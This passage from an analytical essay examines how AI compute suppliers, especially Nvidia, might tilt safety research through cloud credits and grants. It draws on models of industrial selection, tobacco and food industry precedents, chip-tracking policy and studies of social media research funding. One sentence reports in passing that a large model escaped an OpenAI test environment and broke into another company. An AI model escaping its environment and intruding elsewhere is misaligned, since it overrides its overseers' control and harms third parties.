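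The need for GPU capacity connects the argument to Nvidia's business. Closed models also run on chips, so a switch from closed to open models would not automatically increase chip sales. But a chip maker is better off with thousands of buyers than with a few large ones that can bargain over prices or, like Google, design their own chips.

The alliance's technical work needs less compute than one might expect. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, including Amazon, which joined that day. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists what they contribute. Nvidia offers OpenShell, which restricts what an AI agent can see and do, and Garak, which scans language models for weaknesses such as data leaks. Amazon offers Cedar, a language for writing rules about what an agent may access. Members are also drafting guidelines for collecting confidential reports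 of incidents and near misses so that others can learn from them.

Little of this work needs a large cluster, but nearly all of it would make companies more willing to use agents, which benefits anyone who sells compute. Nvidia's stated agenda therefore fits the prediction that a supplier will favour scale-compatible research, and gives little support to the simpler prediction that it will favour whatever uses the most chips. This is weak evidence, because a cybersecurity alliance would have no obvious reason to study caps on training even if no chip maker belonged to it. Some of the tools also use Nvidia's own products. Cisco built its agent-control software on Nvidia's OpenShell, and CrowdStrike is adapting one of Nvidia's open models for cyber defence.

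Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's opposing view in a post. He says Anthropic has never sought a ban on open-weight models and calls the ones without dangerous capabilities a public good. His objection is to the most capable ones, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released and it is very hard to monitor their use. Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argues, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

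The disagreement is largely about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer may differ by field. A software company can release a fix within days, so the Hugging Face example is weak evidence about biological viruses. Amodei wants the decision to be based on the tests, and Nvidia also asks for rigorous evaluation, so research that measured the balance between attack and defence would be useful to both. Neither Anthropic nor Nvidia is a neutral judge of the result. Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to go public. Its post also called for keeping powerful chips out of China, a policy that hurts Nvidia's sales.

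### Nvidia's position on tracking chips

The best record of how a supplier reacts to research that could restrict it comes from the argument over the Chip Security Act. Members of Congress introduced this bill in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China. It would require some way of verifying where the chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method that researchers have discussed most. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

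distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method cannot give an exact address, but if a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia takes too long to respond to a server there, an inspector should visit.

Developing this takes very little compute. Researchers have already demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimated that worldwide use might need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The institute's researchers thought the change to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million.

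Nvidia did not endorse the Chip Security Act. In August 2025 it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that hard-wired controls would give hackers a way in and destroy trust in American technology. The company accepted optional software under the user's control. Its argument against remote shutdown is reasonable, since a switch that can disable a hospital's computers is dangerous in the wrong hands. But the method based on signal delay needs no such switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch. Nvidia was also answering Chinese officials who had questioned whether its chips were secure, and it stood to lose overseas customers if they distrusted its products.

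In December 2025 Nvidia said its new software for monitoring groups of chips was optional, and repeated that the chips had no hardware tracking. The following March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an *MIT Technology Review* interview with Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsors the bill. Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. If Foster is right, technical difficulty was not the main obstacle.

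On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. It also said it trusted Congress to decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and how many. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that calls this a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came a day before Huang was due to face questions from Congress. On 3 December, Huang told senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of such diversion.

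The new rule covers only cloud companies, but a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that smugglers often work through a distributor or shell company that imports chips legally, relabels them and disappears. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery, which may catch some of these cases. The announcement concerns where chips go and who may rent them, so we can infer little from it about how Nvidia would respond to a cap on training in America or Britain, where it is free to sell as many chips as it can make.

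Other suppliers have less to lose from tracking. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips inside its data centres for security reasons, two people familiar with its operations told Reuters. It keeps most of those chips and rents out access to them, so it does not have to persuade foreign buyers to accept tracking devices in chips they own. A Google grant for research on chip tracking would therefore be less surprising than one from Nvidia would have been in 2025.

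### Other reasons for choosing compute-intensive work

If someone sorted several hundred safety papers and found that most reported compute-intensive research, gifts from suppliers would be one explanation. But researchers could have made the same choices without those gifts.

Some risks exist only in large models. A model with a billion parameters could not have escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broken into another company, so nobody could have discovered that danger by studying one. Safety researchers who want to understand the most worrying behaviour have to study the models that show it. This is a stronger reason to use large models than to train new ones. Researchers can often study a model's behaviour by paying the developer for access, and some teams deliberately train small models to misbehave so that they can examine the fault cheaply.

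Experiments may also teach researchers more than cheaper methods do. A proof holds only under its assumptions, and a real system may not meet them. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a group with four GPUs cannot test for this. The long delay in explaining CLIP's results shows how a field can lose time without such experiments. A sceptic could fairly reply that theory has had far less money, so nobody knows how much it would have produced with equal support.

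Many researchers would choose this work even if no supplier sponsored them. They trained as machine-learning engineers, they enjoy building things, and AI companies hire people who have worked with large models. The Alignment Project funds theory even though AWS and Microsoft are among its backers, which suggests that a shortage of theoretical work need not come from a supplier's veto. But a company can still influence researchers it doesn't sponsor. The rush to study BERT suggests that a free model can steer research much as free chips can.

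These explanations concern how much compute researchers use, so they would not explain a shortage of research on limits on training, if there proved to be one. Such research needs little compute and concerns the largest models. One reason for a shortage might be that the work requires lawyers, economists and specialists in hardware security, who may publish where a search for AI safety papers would miss them. Researchers might also lose interest in policies that no government seems likely to adopt. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that location verification made sense only while the US government cared about restricting China's access to chips, and that this might not last. By November 2026 the Senate was considering three chip-security bills for inclusion in its annual defence legislation. If political demand drives this research, work on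 chip tracking should have grown over that year, even among groups that depend on Nvidia's chips.

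## How selective support can tilt a field of honest researchers

A company can change what a field believes or studies without changing anyone's mind, by finding researchers whose existing methods suit it and helping them do more work. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection. Arguments about sponsorship often stall because critics accuse researchers of bending their results, and researchers reply, often truthfully, that nobody has influenced them. Under industrial selection, that reply can be true and the field can still tilt towards the sponsor.

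### The heart drugs

Holman and Bruner's main example is a class of drugs for arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats). Most heart attacks begin with an arrhythmia, so it seemed likely that suppressing arrhythmias would save lives. When Bernard Lown of Harvard proposed the idea in 1979, he warned that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether they survived.

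Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and tested whether a drug reduced arrhythmias, which takes days or weeks. Testing whether it helps patients live longer takes years and costs far more. Drug companies sought out researchers like them. Manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths would be unreasonably expensive. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them.

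During the 1980s the quick test became the default, even among researchers who took no company money. Then a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

The companies did not need to corrupt anyone. Morganroth recommended the same method in 1986 as in 1978, and many company-funded researchers played leading parts in the trial that exposed the danger. Winkle's case is the clearest evidence of selection. The companies funded him at first, but cancelled his contracts after he noticed a risk of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. As far as the record shows, they did not ask him to alter a result.

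However, the quick test was also cheap, so researchers short of money might have adopted it without a sponsor. A single historical case can't separate the effect of company funding from the appeal of a fast answer, but researchers can do so in a simulation by removing the funding and keeping everything else the same.

### Holman and Bruner's model

Holman and Bruner simulate 20 researchers who are trying to find out which of two options is better. Option A, giving no drug, succeeds 50% of the time, and option B, giving the drug, succeeds 45% of the time. In each round every researcher repeatedly tries whichever option currently seems better to them. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. Earlier models of scientific communities work in much the same way, and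 Holman and Bruner add four features:

1. **Methods differ.** Each researcher has personal success rates for the two options, drawn at random around 0.5 and 0.45. Someone who counts suppressed arrhythmias might record a rate of 0.52 for the drug, and someone who counts survivors might record 0.40.
2. **The company funds selectively.** In the main simulations it supports anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 0.48, which is 0.03 more than the true figure.
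3. **Funding buys output.** Researchers run between 50 and 100 trials a round on their own. Company funding adds 20 more in one set of simulations and 100 more in another.
4. **Newcomers copy productive researchers.** In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher, picked at random, leaves. The replacement learns a method from one of the others, and someone who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be the teacher.

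Funding therefore immediately increases the share of evidence from methods that make the drug look better than it is. It also helps those methods spread later. A researcher who runs 75 trials unaided and receives funding for 100 more is 2.3 times as likely to train the next newcomer as an equally able colleague without funding. The researchers in Holman and Bruner's model never consider who pays them, so unconscious loyalty to a sponsor cannot explain the result.

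Even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. Differing methods caused some errors even without a sponsor, because a flattering method could spread by luck. When everyone used the same method, industrial selection disappeared, since the company had no reason to prefer one researcher over another. These results show that the mechanism can work among honest and rational people. They do not show how strong it is in any real field, because Holman and Bruner chose the numbers rather than measuring them.

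The assumption that the company knows in advance exactly how each researcher's method will perform seems especially generous to the company. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, suspected that this assumption was driving the result. They built a version with 100 researchers in which the company starts without this knowledge and learns only from the results of people it has funded. Half the time it decides at random whether to fund someone, so that it can discover researchers it would otherwise overlook. To their surprise, the company could still prevent agreement on the truth, and when methods varied widely it could lead the community to agree on the false answer. A sponsor may therefore be able to produce the same tilt without a plan, by trying various grants and renewing the ones whose results it likes.

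A field can also drift without a sponsor. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) studies how willingness to take risks spreads through science by a similar process, in which successful laboratories produce the next generation. A shift towards one kind of work is therefore not enough to show that sponsorship caused it.

### Why neutral public funding can make the tilt worse

Holman and Bruner tested an obvious remedy, adding a public funder with no stake in the answer, and found that it could backfire.

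In one version of their model, the public funder supports any researcher who runs at least 75 trials a round, no matter who paid for them. Suppose two researchers can each run 60 trials on their own, and the company likes only one researcher's method. It pays for 20 more trials by that researcher, who reaches 80 and qualifies for public funding too. The other stays at 60 and gets nothing from either funder. The public funder has no preference between the methods, but because it rewards output, it adds its support to the researcher the company chose. Something like this may have happened with the heart drugs, since many of the company-funded researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

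In a second version of the model, the public funder ignores trials that the company paid for. It now treats both researchers as having an output of 60, and the community reaches the better option much more often. But the funder has to know which work the company supported. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that the funder in the model has this information, while real funding declarations are seriously flawed. Support in the form of compute is even harder to trace, because a list of publications seldom shows which ones depended on donated chips.

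Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto tested a funder that instead chooses at random. Such a funder needs no information about sponsors, and with it in place, methods had to differ more before the company could pull the community towards the wrong answer. They don't propose funding projects regardless of quality, and most real lottery schemes reject weak proposals before drawing from the rest.

*Bending pharmaceutical science* (Beyermann, 2025) describes how drug approval rules provide a different kind of protection, by reducing the variety of methods in use and so leaving a company fewer to select from. Drug regulators can insist on certain kinds of evidence, but nobody has that authority over AI safety research. Its methods range from mathematical proofs to experiments on very large models, so a sponsor has plenty of choice.

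### Choosing which results people hear about

Companies can influence people who rely on research without interfering in the research itself. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models one way of doing this, called selective sharing. In the paper's example, the tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers in 1954, emphasising the studies that suited the industry and casting doubt on the rest.

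In the model, scientists test a new treatment that works slightly more often than the old one. Policymakers run no tests, but hear directly from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every genuine result that happens to favour the old treatment and no others. In many simulations the scientists correctly agreed that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse.

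The propagandist depends on studies that mislead by chance. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each scientist tries it on ten patients, about 26% of the studies will record fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists would then produce about five misleading studies a round without any misconduct. With 100 patients per study, the proportion falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it falls below 0.1%. Large studies protect policymakers, and so does listening to more scientists. Adding scientists often does not help if policymakers still listen to the same number, because the extra studies give the propagandist more to choose from.

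Weatherall and colleagues compare selectively sharing other people's results with a company running its own studies and publishing only the ones it likes. Such a company does best by making each study as small as possible. If it tests the new treatment on 1,000 patients in one study, the treatment will almost certainly look good and the company will have nothing to publish. If it runs 1,000 studies of one patient each, the treatment will fail in about 450, and the company can publish those. Sharing other people's results is often more effective than running studies, as well as cheaper and less likely to arouse suspicion. They also expect it to work well alongside industrial selection, because a company that has funded researchers with convenient methods will find more convenient results to share.

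A compute supplier has little reason to support only one side of a dispute between two alignment methods if it would sell the same number of chips whichever method won. It has more reason to do so in disputes over policy. Nvidia's account of how an open-weight model helped Hugging Face contain a break-in, for example, is true and favours the company's position.

### Paying for good research on something else

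A company whose product causes harm can fund accurate research on other causes of the same harm. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how the tobacco industry publicised the work of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who studied asbestos. Hueper was right that asbestos causes lung cancer, and people who worked with it needed to know. But he also regularly testified as an expert witness that asbestos, not smoking, had made patients ill.

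*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) reports that the tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research announced in 1986 that it had given more than $130 million to independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's health effects. Lawyers usually chose the grants, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. Even the unrelated grants were useful to the industry at a 1990 trial in Mississippi, where jurors were given a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

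O'Connor and Freeborn use probability to show how accurate research can mislead a careful reader. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that sugary drinks are making people obese and, separately, a 40% chance that lack of exercise is. When they learn that obesity has risen, they should raise the figure for drinks to 77%, because drinks would help explain the rise. If new research then convinces them that lack of exercise is certainly a cause, they should lower that figure to 63%, because less of the rise is left to explain. They now have less reason to support a tax on sugary drinks, although they have learned nothing new about the drinks themselves. Coca-Cola has funded and promoted a great deal of research on exercise.

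Even if this person has reasoned correctly and knows more than before, O'Connor and Freeborn argue that harm comes from an imbalance in the evidence. Equally thorough research on drinks might have pushed the figure back up, but the company paid for research on exercise. Their argument is convincing only if nobody else pays for the missing research. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded work on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded work on sugar and heart disease. Each industry was trying to distract from its own product, but together they paid for research on both.

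Compute suppliers compete with each other, but they would all lose sales if governments limited AI's total use of compute. A rival supplier therefore has no commercial reason to fund research supporting limits, whereas the egg producers had one to fund the case against sugar. Research supporting limits would have to rely on funding from governments, charities or companies that don't sell compute.

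Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies already use distraction. One of their examples is a Facebook study which argued that users were more responsible for political polarisation than the company's algorithm. Another is company support for research on labels that discourage people from sharing falsehoods. A compute supplier could do the same by funding plenty of good research on how people misuse models and very little on whether training ever larger models adds to the danger.

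A grant list with that pattern would not prove motive. Abdalla and Abdalla stress that we know what tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits uncovered their internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim to know what technology companies intend. The tobacco companies' own research had also linked smoking to disease before they began their campaign, and nobody has shown that a chip maker is hiding comparable knowledge.

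### Why credits favour some topics even if the supplier doesn't

In all of these examples the sponsor wants a particular outcome. Cloud credits can tilt a field even if the supplier has no preference, because they help only research that needs compute. Choosing recipients by lottery, as the British government's cloud access scheme does, would not correct this, since people with no use for cloud computing have no reason to enter.

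*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) makes a similar point about computer science as a whole. An idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas that don't suit them can look like failures, which delays progress, and all of this can happen without anyone wanting it.

How strongly credits steer research depends on what the recipient was already spending on computing. A laboratory that pays $50,000 a year for cloud computing can use credits instead and spend the savings on a student or on interviews, so the gift is nearly as flexible as money. But most of the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed had no cloud budget for credits to free up. Credits probably have the most influence on the choices of groups with the least money.

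The type of credit also matters. Credits for a company's AI models can help a mathematician look for a proof or a lawyer compare statutes, even if neither studies AI models directly. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) reports that Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted places on its paid service for scientific research groups. Such gifts should favour compute-intensive topics less than chip-hours do, but they still tie researchers to one company's product.

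There is some evidence that research choices vary with the form of a gift. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, examined 104,226 scientific papers that cite AI models. Papers whose authors acknowledged company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to engage with an open-weight model than otherwise similar papers. Papers whose authors acknowledged donated hardware or time on shared supercomputers were 1.1 points more likely to do so. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest this may be because a donated chip can run any model, while credits work only on one company's platform.

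The finding is fragile. Adjusting for the larger models that recipients used removes about half of the gap for credits, and the gap is no longer statistically significant among papers with complete information about the authors' countries. The researchers who applied for credits may also have been those who already wanted a closed model. The study covers which models scientists used, not which questions they asked, though *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports skewed topics in another field.

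### A worked illustration

A small effect on output can gradually change who works in a field. Suppose 100 safety researchers each complete one project a year, and half of them do compute-intensive work. Credits then raise that half's output by 50% and do nothing for the others. Each year a tenth of the researchers leave, regardless of their methods. The same number of newcomers replace them and, as in Holman and Bruner's model, copy methods in proportion to output.

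If *s* is the share of researchers doing compute-intensive work, then:

next year's share = 0.9*s* + 0.1 × 1.5*s* ÷ (1.5*s* + 1 − *s*)

The first term covers the people who stay. The fraction after it is the share of all projects that are compute-intensive, which is also the share of newcomers who take up that work. As soon as the credits arrive, the field completes 75 compute-intensive projects and 50 others, so 60% of its projects are compute-intensive. Six of the ten newcomers therefore choose compute-intensive work, replacing five departing researchers who did it, and the share of researchers doing this work rises from 50% to 51%.

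| Years after credits begin | Share of researchers doing compute-intensive work | Share of output that is compute-intensive | Other projects completed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 50 |
| 1 | 51% | 61% | 49 |
| 5 | 55% | 65% | 45 |
| 10 | 60% | 69% | 40 |
| 20 | 68% | 77% | 32 |

Most of the change in output comes immediately and would disappear if the credits ended. The mix of researchers changes more slowly, but that change lasts longer. If the supplier withdrew after ten years, the compute-intensive share of output would fall from 69% to 60% and stay there, because newcomers would be copying a field in which 60% of researchers did that kind of work.

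The last column helps show whether gifts add research or displace it. Nobody in this example abandons a project to get credits, and after one year there are 26 or 27 extra compute-intensive projects and only one fewer of the others. After ten years, the field completes ten fewer of the others, a drop of one fifth. A gift can therefore add research at first and displace it later, as people retire and their successors learn different methods.

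The supplier in this illustration supports all compute-intensive work alike. If it gave credits only to scale-compatible projects, the same arithmetic would apply to those projects, and even compute-intensive research on limits would shrink relative to them.

### When the effect shrinks or vanishes

The assumed 50% increase in output may be too high, because researchers can't always use what they win. Lavinda examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or compute, and found that seven reported no measure of use or results. She also traced her own award of 25 places on an AI service at an American university. University policy required her to ask permission even for a free tool, and 18 days after asking she had received only an automatic ticket. If credits raised output by only 10%, the compute-intensive share of researchers in the illustration would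 reach about 52% after ten years, a change that would be hard to detect in a real field.

The increase might also fade. According to Allen and Taufer, the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months. A supplier that gave the same number of chip-hours each year would cover a shrinking share of any experiment at that scale.

Newcomers may not copy the most productive researchers either. Supervisors with more funding do tend to train more students, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which funding leads to publications and publications to prestigious posts. But a student may avoid a crowded subject, or choose one because few people understand it. If half the newcomers copied a researcher at random, the share after ten years would be about 55% rather than 60%. The illustration also keeps the field at 100 people, whereas in a growing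 field other work could lose share without shrinking.

Safety researchers plainly differ in how much compute they need. If they didn't, credits would help them all equally and the tilt would disappear. It would also disappear if somebody gave the other researchers enough cash to raise their output by 50% as well. The share of compute-intensive work would then stay at 50%, however large the gift of credits. The Alignment Project's cash grants could help in this way. Comparing the sums alone can't show whether the grants are large enough, because that depends on how much extra work each kind of researcher gets done with the support.

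## What sponsorship has done to the choice of topics in other fields

Food, tobacco, gambling and social media companies have mostly sponsored research on topics that suited them. Researchers have often shown this just by counting sponsored papers by topic. It has been much harder to show that the money changed what a whole field studied, because a company can pick scientists who were already working on the topics it likes.

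### Food, tobacco and gambling

In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects research agendas. According to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), 19 of the studies showed that companies favour research on things they can sell as products. Medical companies tend to fund work on drugs and devices, and food companies tend to fund work on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, rather than whole diets.

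The other 17 of the 36 studies used different methods from the 19, and did not find the opposite. Seven drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, and described companies setting research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them in court. Ten asked researchers about their experiences, and found that industry funding went along with a shift towards applied work with commercial uses.

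Fabbri's group also searched the websites of ten of the largest food companies for university projects the companies had funded, then traced the resulting papers. Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars gave enough detail. Of the 204 papers the group found, about 41% dealt with physical activity and 11% with highly processed food, which both companies sell. Nearly a third of the papers did not mention company funding.

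In *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, Akl and Khamis (2019) take these figures as a sign that companies steer research away from health problems they might be blamed for. They also cite a study of Spanish health organisations that received money from Coca-Cola. About 70% of the organisations' articles suited the company's marketing because they treated inactivity, rather than sugar, as the risk factor for obesity.

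The 41% is hard to interpret because Fabbri's group did not count the topics of similar papers that had no company money. If exercise is a popular subject among obesity researchers in general, Coca-Cola's share may be ordinary. The difference between the companies is more informative. Of the 24 papers from Mars projects, 23 dealt with nutrients and one with physical activity, while nearly half of the Coca-Cola papers dealt with physical activity. If both companies had simply funded popular topics, their topics would have been more alike. Some of the difference was inevitable, though, because a cocoa research centre would be expected to study what cocoa contains.

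Lisa Bero, who worked on both the review and the food study, described a starker case from the tobacco industry at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Five tobacco companies funded research through the Center for Indoor Air Research. Its peer-reviewed projects studied such topics as carpet fumes and whether an office plant improves the air, and none focused on secondhand smoke. The center also funded research on secondhand smoke, but without peer review, and the results appeared in court cases rather than journals.

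That skew is clear even without a comparison group, because a body set up to study indoor air is very unlikely to have overlooked secondhand smoke by accident. But it doesn't show that any scientist changed topic. A specialist in carpet fumes may have been studying them for years before the center offered a grant. The same doubt applies to Bero's gambling example, in which industry-funded research tends to stress the psychological or genetic traits of people who become addicted. The companies may have funded psychologists and geneticists who already thought about addiction that way.

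### Two nutrition studies with a comparison group

Comparing sponsored studies with others on the same subject is a better test than counting sponsored studies alone. In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues (2017) examined 213 randomised trials of nutritional treatments for obesity. They found that 33.1% of the industry-funded trials addressed dietary behaviours, compared with 66.9% of the others, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002).

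Those percentages add up to 100. That may be a coincidence, or they may show how the trials of dietary behaviour were divided between the two kinds of funder. If they do, a reader would need to know what share of all 213 trials industry paid for before calling the result a skew. Researchers also gave little attention to how processed the food was, whoever funded the trial, so company money cannot fully explain that gap.

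In a companion paper with the same main title, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero (2017) examined 121 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. They found no statistically significant difference in topics between industry-funded studies and the rest. People who doubt that sponsorship skews research could cite this result, especially since the researchers expected the opposite.

It is weak evidence, however, because only 8.3% of the studies, about ten, disclosed food industry sponsorship. If half of the other studies had covered some topic and only two of the ten sponsored ones had, the difference would still not have been statistically significant. Undisclosed sponsorship also puts some sponsored studies in the comparison group, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. Comparisons of AI safety papers by declared support will have both problems, particularly if few authors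 mention their cloud credits.

### Social media research

Bak-Coleman and three colleagues tried to work around missing disclosures by looking for company ties themselves. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, published in January 2026, they examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each author, they looked for any year in which that person had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from one of them, or written a paper with their staff.

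They took this information from OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, and from the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand. An article counted as tied if at least one author had a connection recent enough that the journal's rules required its disclosure. The limit was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

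By this measure, 49% of the articles (roughly 145) had a tie, but a reader could have discovered one from the article itself in only 20% (roughly 60). The 20% includes ties shown anywhere in the article, from the authors' affiliations to the acknowledgements. Formal declarations of competing interests appeared in just 13%. In 227 articles the authors stated that they had no competing interests, but the researchers found a tie in 42% of those.

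Ties are defined broadly here. The most common kind was a joint paper with a company employee, which some authors may not have considered a competing interest. But the mix of joint papers, funding and employment was about the same for disclosed and undisclosed ties, so confusion about joint papers probably doesn't explain most of the nondisclosure. An article also counts as tied if even one author has a tie, so articles by large teams will count more often.

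The true figure could well be higher than 49%. When the researchers checked academic editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors. About a third of the 80 editors had a tie, and none of the published articles disclosed one. The researchers estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie somewhere among their authors, editors and reviewers, assuming that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

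Only 21% of the authors had ever received funding from a company or worked with its staff. The researchers added up the years in which each author had such a tie, counting each company separately. The average was 1.27 years and the maximum was 33, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more articles in the sample almost always had a tie. One would expect this pattern from industrial selection, in which a sponsor backs people whose work already suits it. It would also appear if companies approached whoever was famous, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the ties or the fame came first.

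They looked for topic skew by grouping the articles according to the earlier work each one cited, which produced five clusters of 31 to 82 articles. Without skew, about half the articles in each cluster should have had ties. Three clusters, on mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks, roughly fitted that expectation. Ties were more common than expected in the cluster on how people share misinformation, which included many experiments with false headlines. Ties were scarce in the cluster on platform dynamics, the research most likely to reveal harm from a platform's own design.

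The misinformation cluster had nearly twice as many articles as the one on platform dynamics, but each was cited about half as often, so the two clusters had about the same number of citations in total. The researchers suggest that company funding may have helped produce the extra articles. If so, the companies enlarged a topic that other scientists found less interesting.

Another possible explanation is that a handful of productive laboratories could account for much of the excess of ties in misinformation research. Much of the company support went to very few people, and scientists who work together tend to cite the same papers, so this way of grouping articles will often put a laboratory's whole output into one cluster. Company ties would still be skewed toward certain topics, but the skew might reflect whom the companies happened to know rather than which questions they wanted answered.

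### How close social media research is to compute

Social media researchers depend on the companies they study for data, for experiments on the platforms and even for basic facts about how the platforms work. Even a generous grant cannot buy a university the right to change what a million people see on Facebook. Many safety researchers depend on donated compute in a similar way. Chips, unlike that kind of access, are for sale, but few academic groups can afford them. The two kinds of dependence can overlap. The study discloses that two of its four authors belong to a university centre that has received funding and credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, from one of the companies in the study.

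Researchers depend less on any one compute supplier than on a platform, though. A researcher whom Amazon turns down can apply to Google, or rent chips with money from a charity, while only Meta can provide access to the inside of Facebook. A platform also has to know what an experiment is about before running it, so it has a chance to refuse, whereas a supplier that hands out credits by lottery may never learn what they were used for. Compute gifts are therefore likely to skew the choice of topics less than platform access does, at least where the supplier does not choose the projects.

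Researchers on a topic can also have few ties to companies for innocent reasons. A mathematician who models how rumours spread through a network may not need anything from Meta, and a lawyer who studies caps on training doesn't need chips. If few papers on caps had supplier support, the obvious reason would be that their authors never asked for it. The gifts would harm research on caps only if they drew researchers away to better-supported topics or kept new ones from taking it up.

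### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money it takes to draw scientists into new topics. He studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds ideas that scientists propose but also issues calls for research on topics it chooses, with money set aside for them. For each call, Myers could see which scientists applied, how much money was on offer, and how far the topic was from their earlier work.

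He measured that distance with an algorithm that compares the words in two documents, such as a call for applications and a scientist's past papers:

similarity of *a* and *b* = sum over all topics of (weight of the topic in *a* × weight of the topic in *b*)

A topic's weight in a document rises with the number of times it appears there and falls with the square root of how common it is in general. The score multiplies a shared topic's weights in the two documents, so a topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much, other things being equal. By this measure, two papers that both mention an obscure virus are much more closely related than two that both mention cells.

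Money attracted applicants, but the similarity of a scientist's work to the funding call mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the main estimate from an early version of the paper, that a scientist would want four times the funding, or about $1 million more a year, to change direction by one standard deviation.

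Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a project of average similarity would be to develop a DNA vaccine against the monkey version of HIV. He estimates that the team would need the prospect of a fourfold increase in funding to prefer the HIV project to the dengue one. That is a small change of topic, since most outsiders would say that both projects involve testing vaccines on monkeys.

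Nobody has shown that the same price applies to AI, but if it did, Nvidia's British pledge of $50 million a year would move only about 50 scientists by one such step. The money could pay for far more work by people whose topics already suited the company. Myers's result therefore makes it more likely that a supplier would tilt safety research by choosing whom to fund than by getting researchers to change topics.

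The estimate may be too high for AI. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so the topics were often ones scientists had been avoiding. It should cost less to draw people into a subject they already find attractive, as large language models are for many computer scientists. AI researchers may also switch topics more easily, since the same programming skills apply to many questions.

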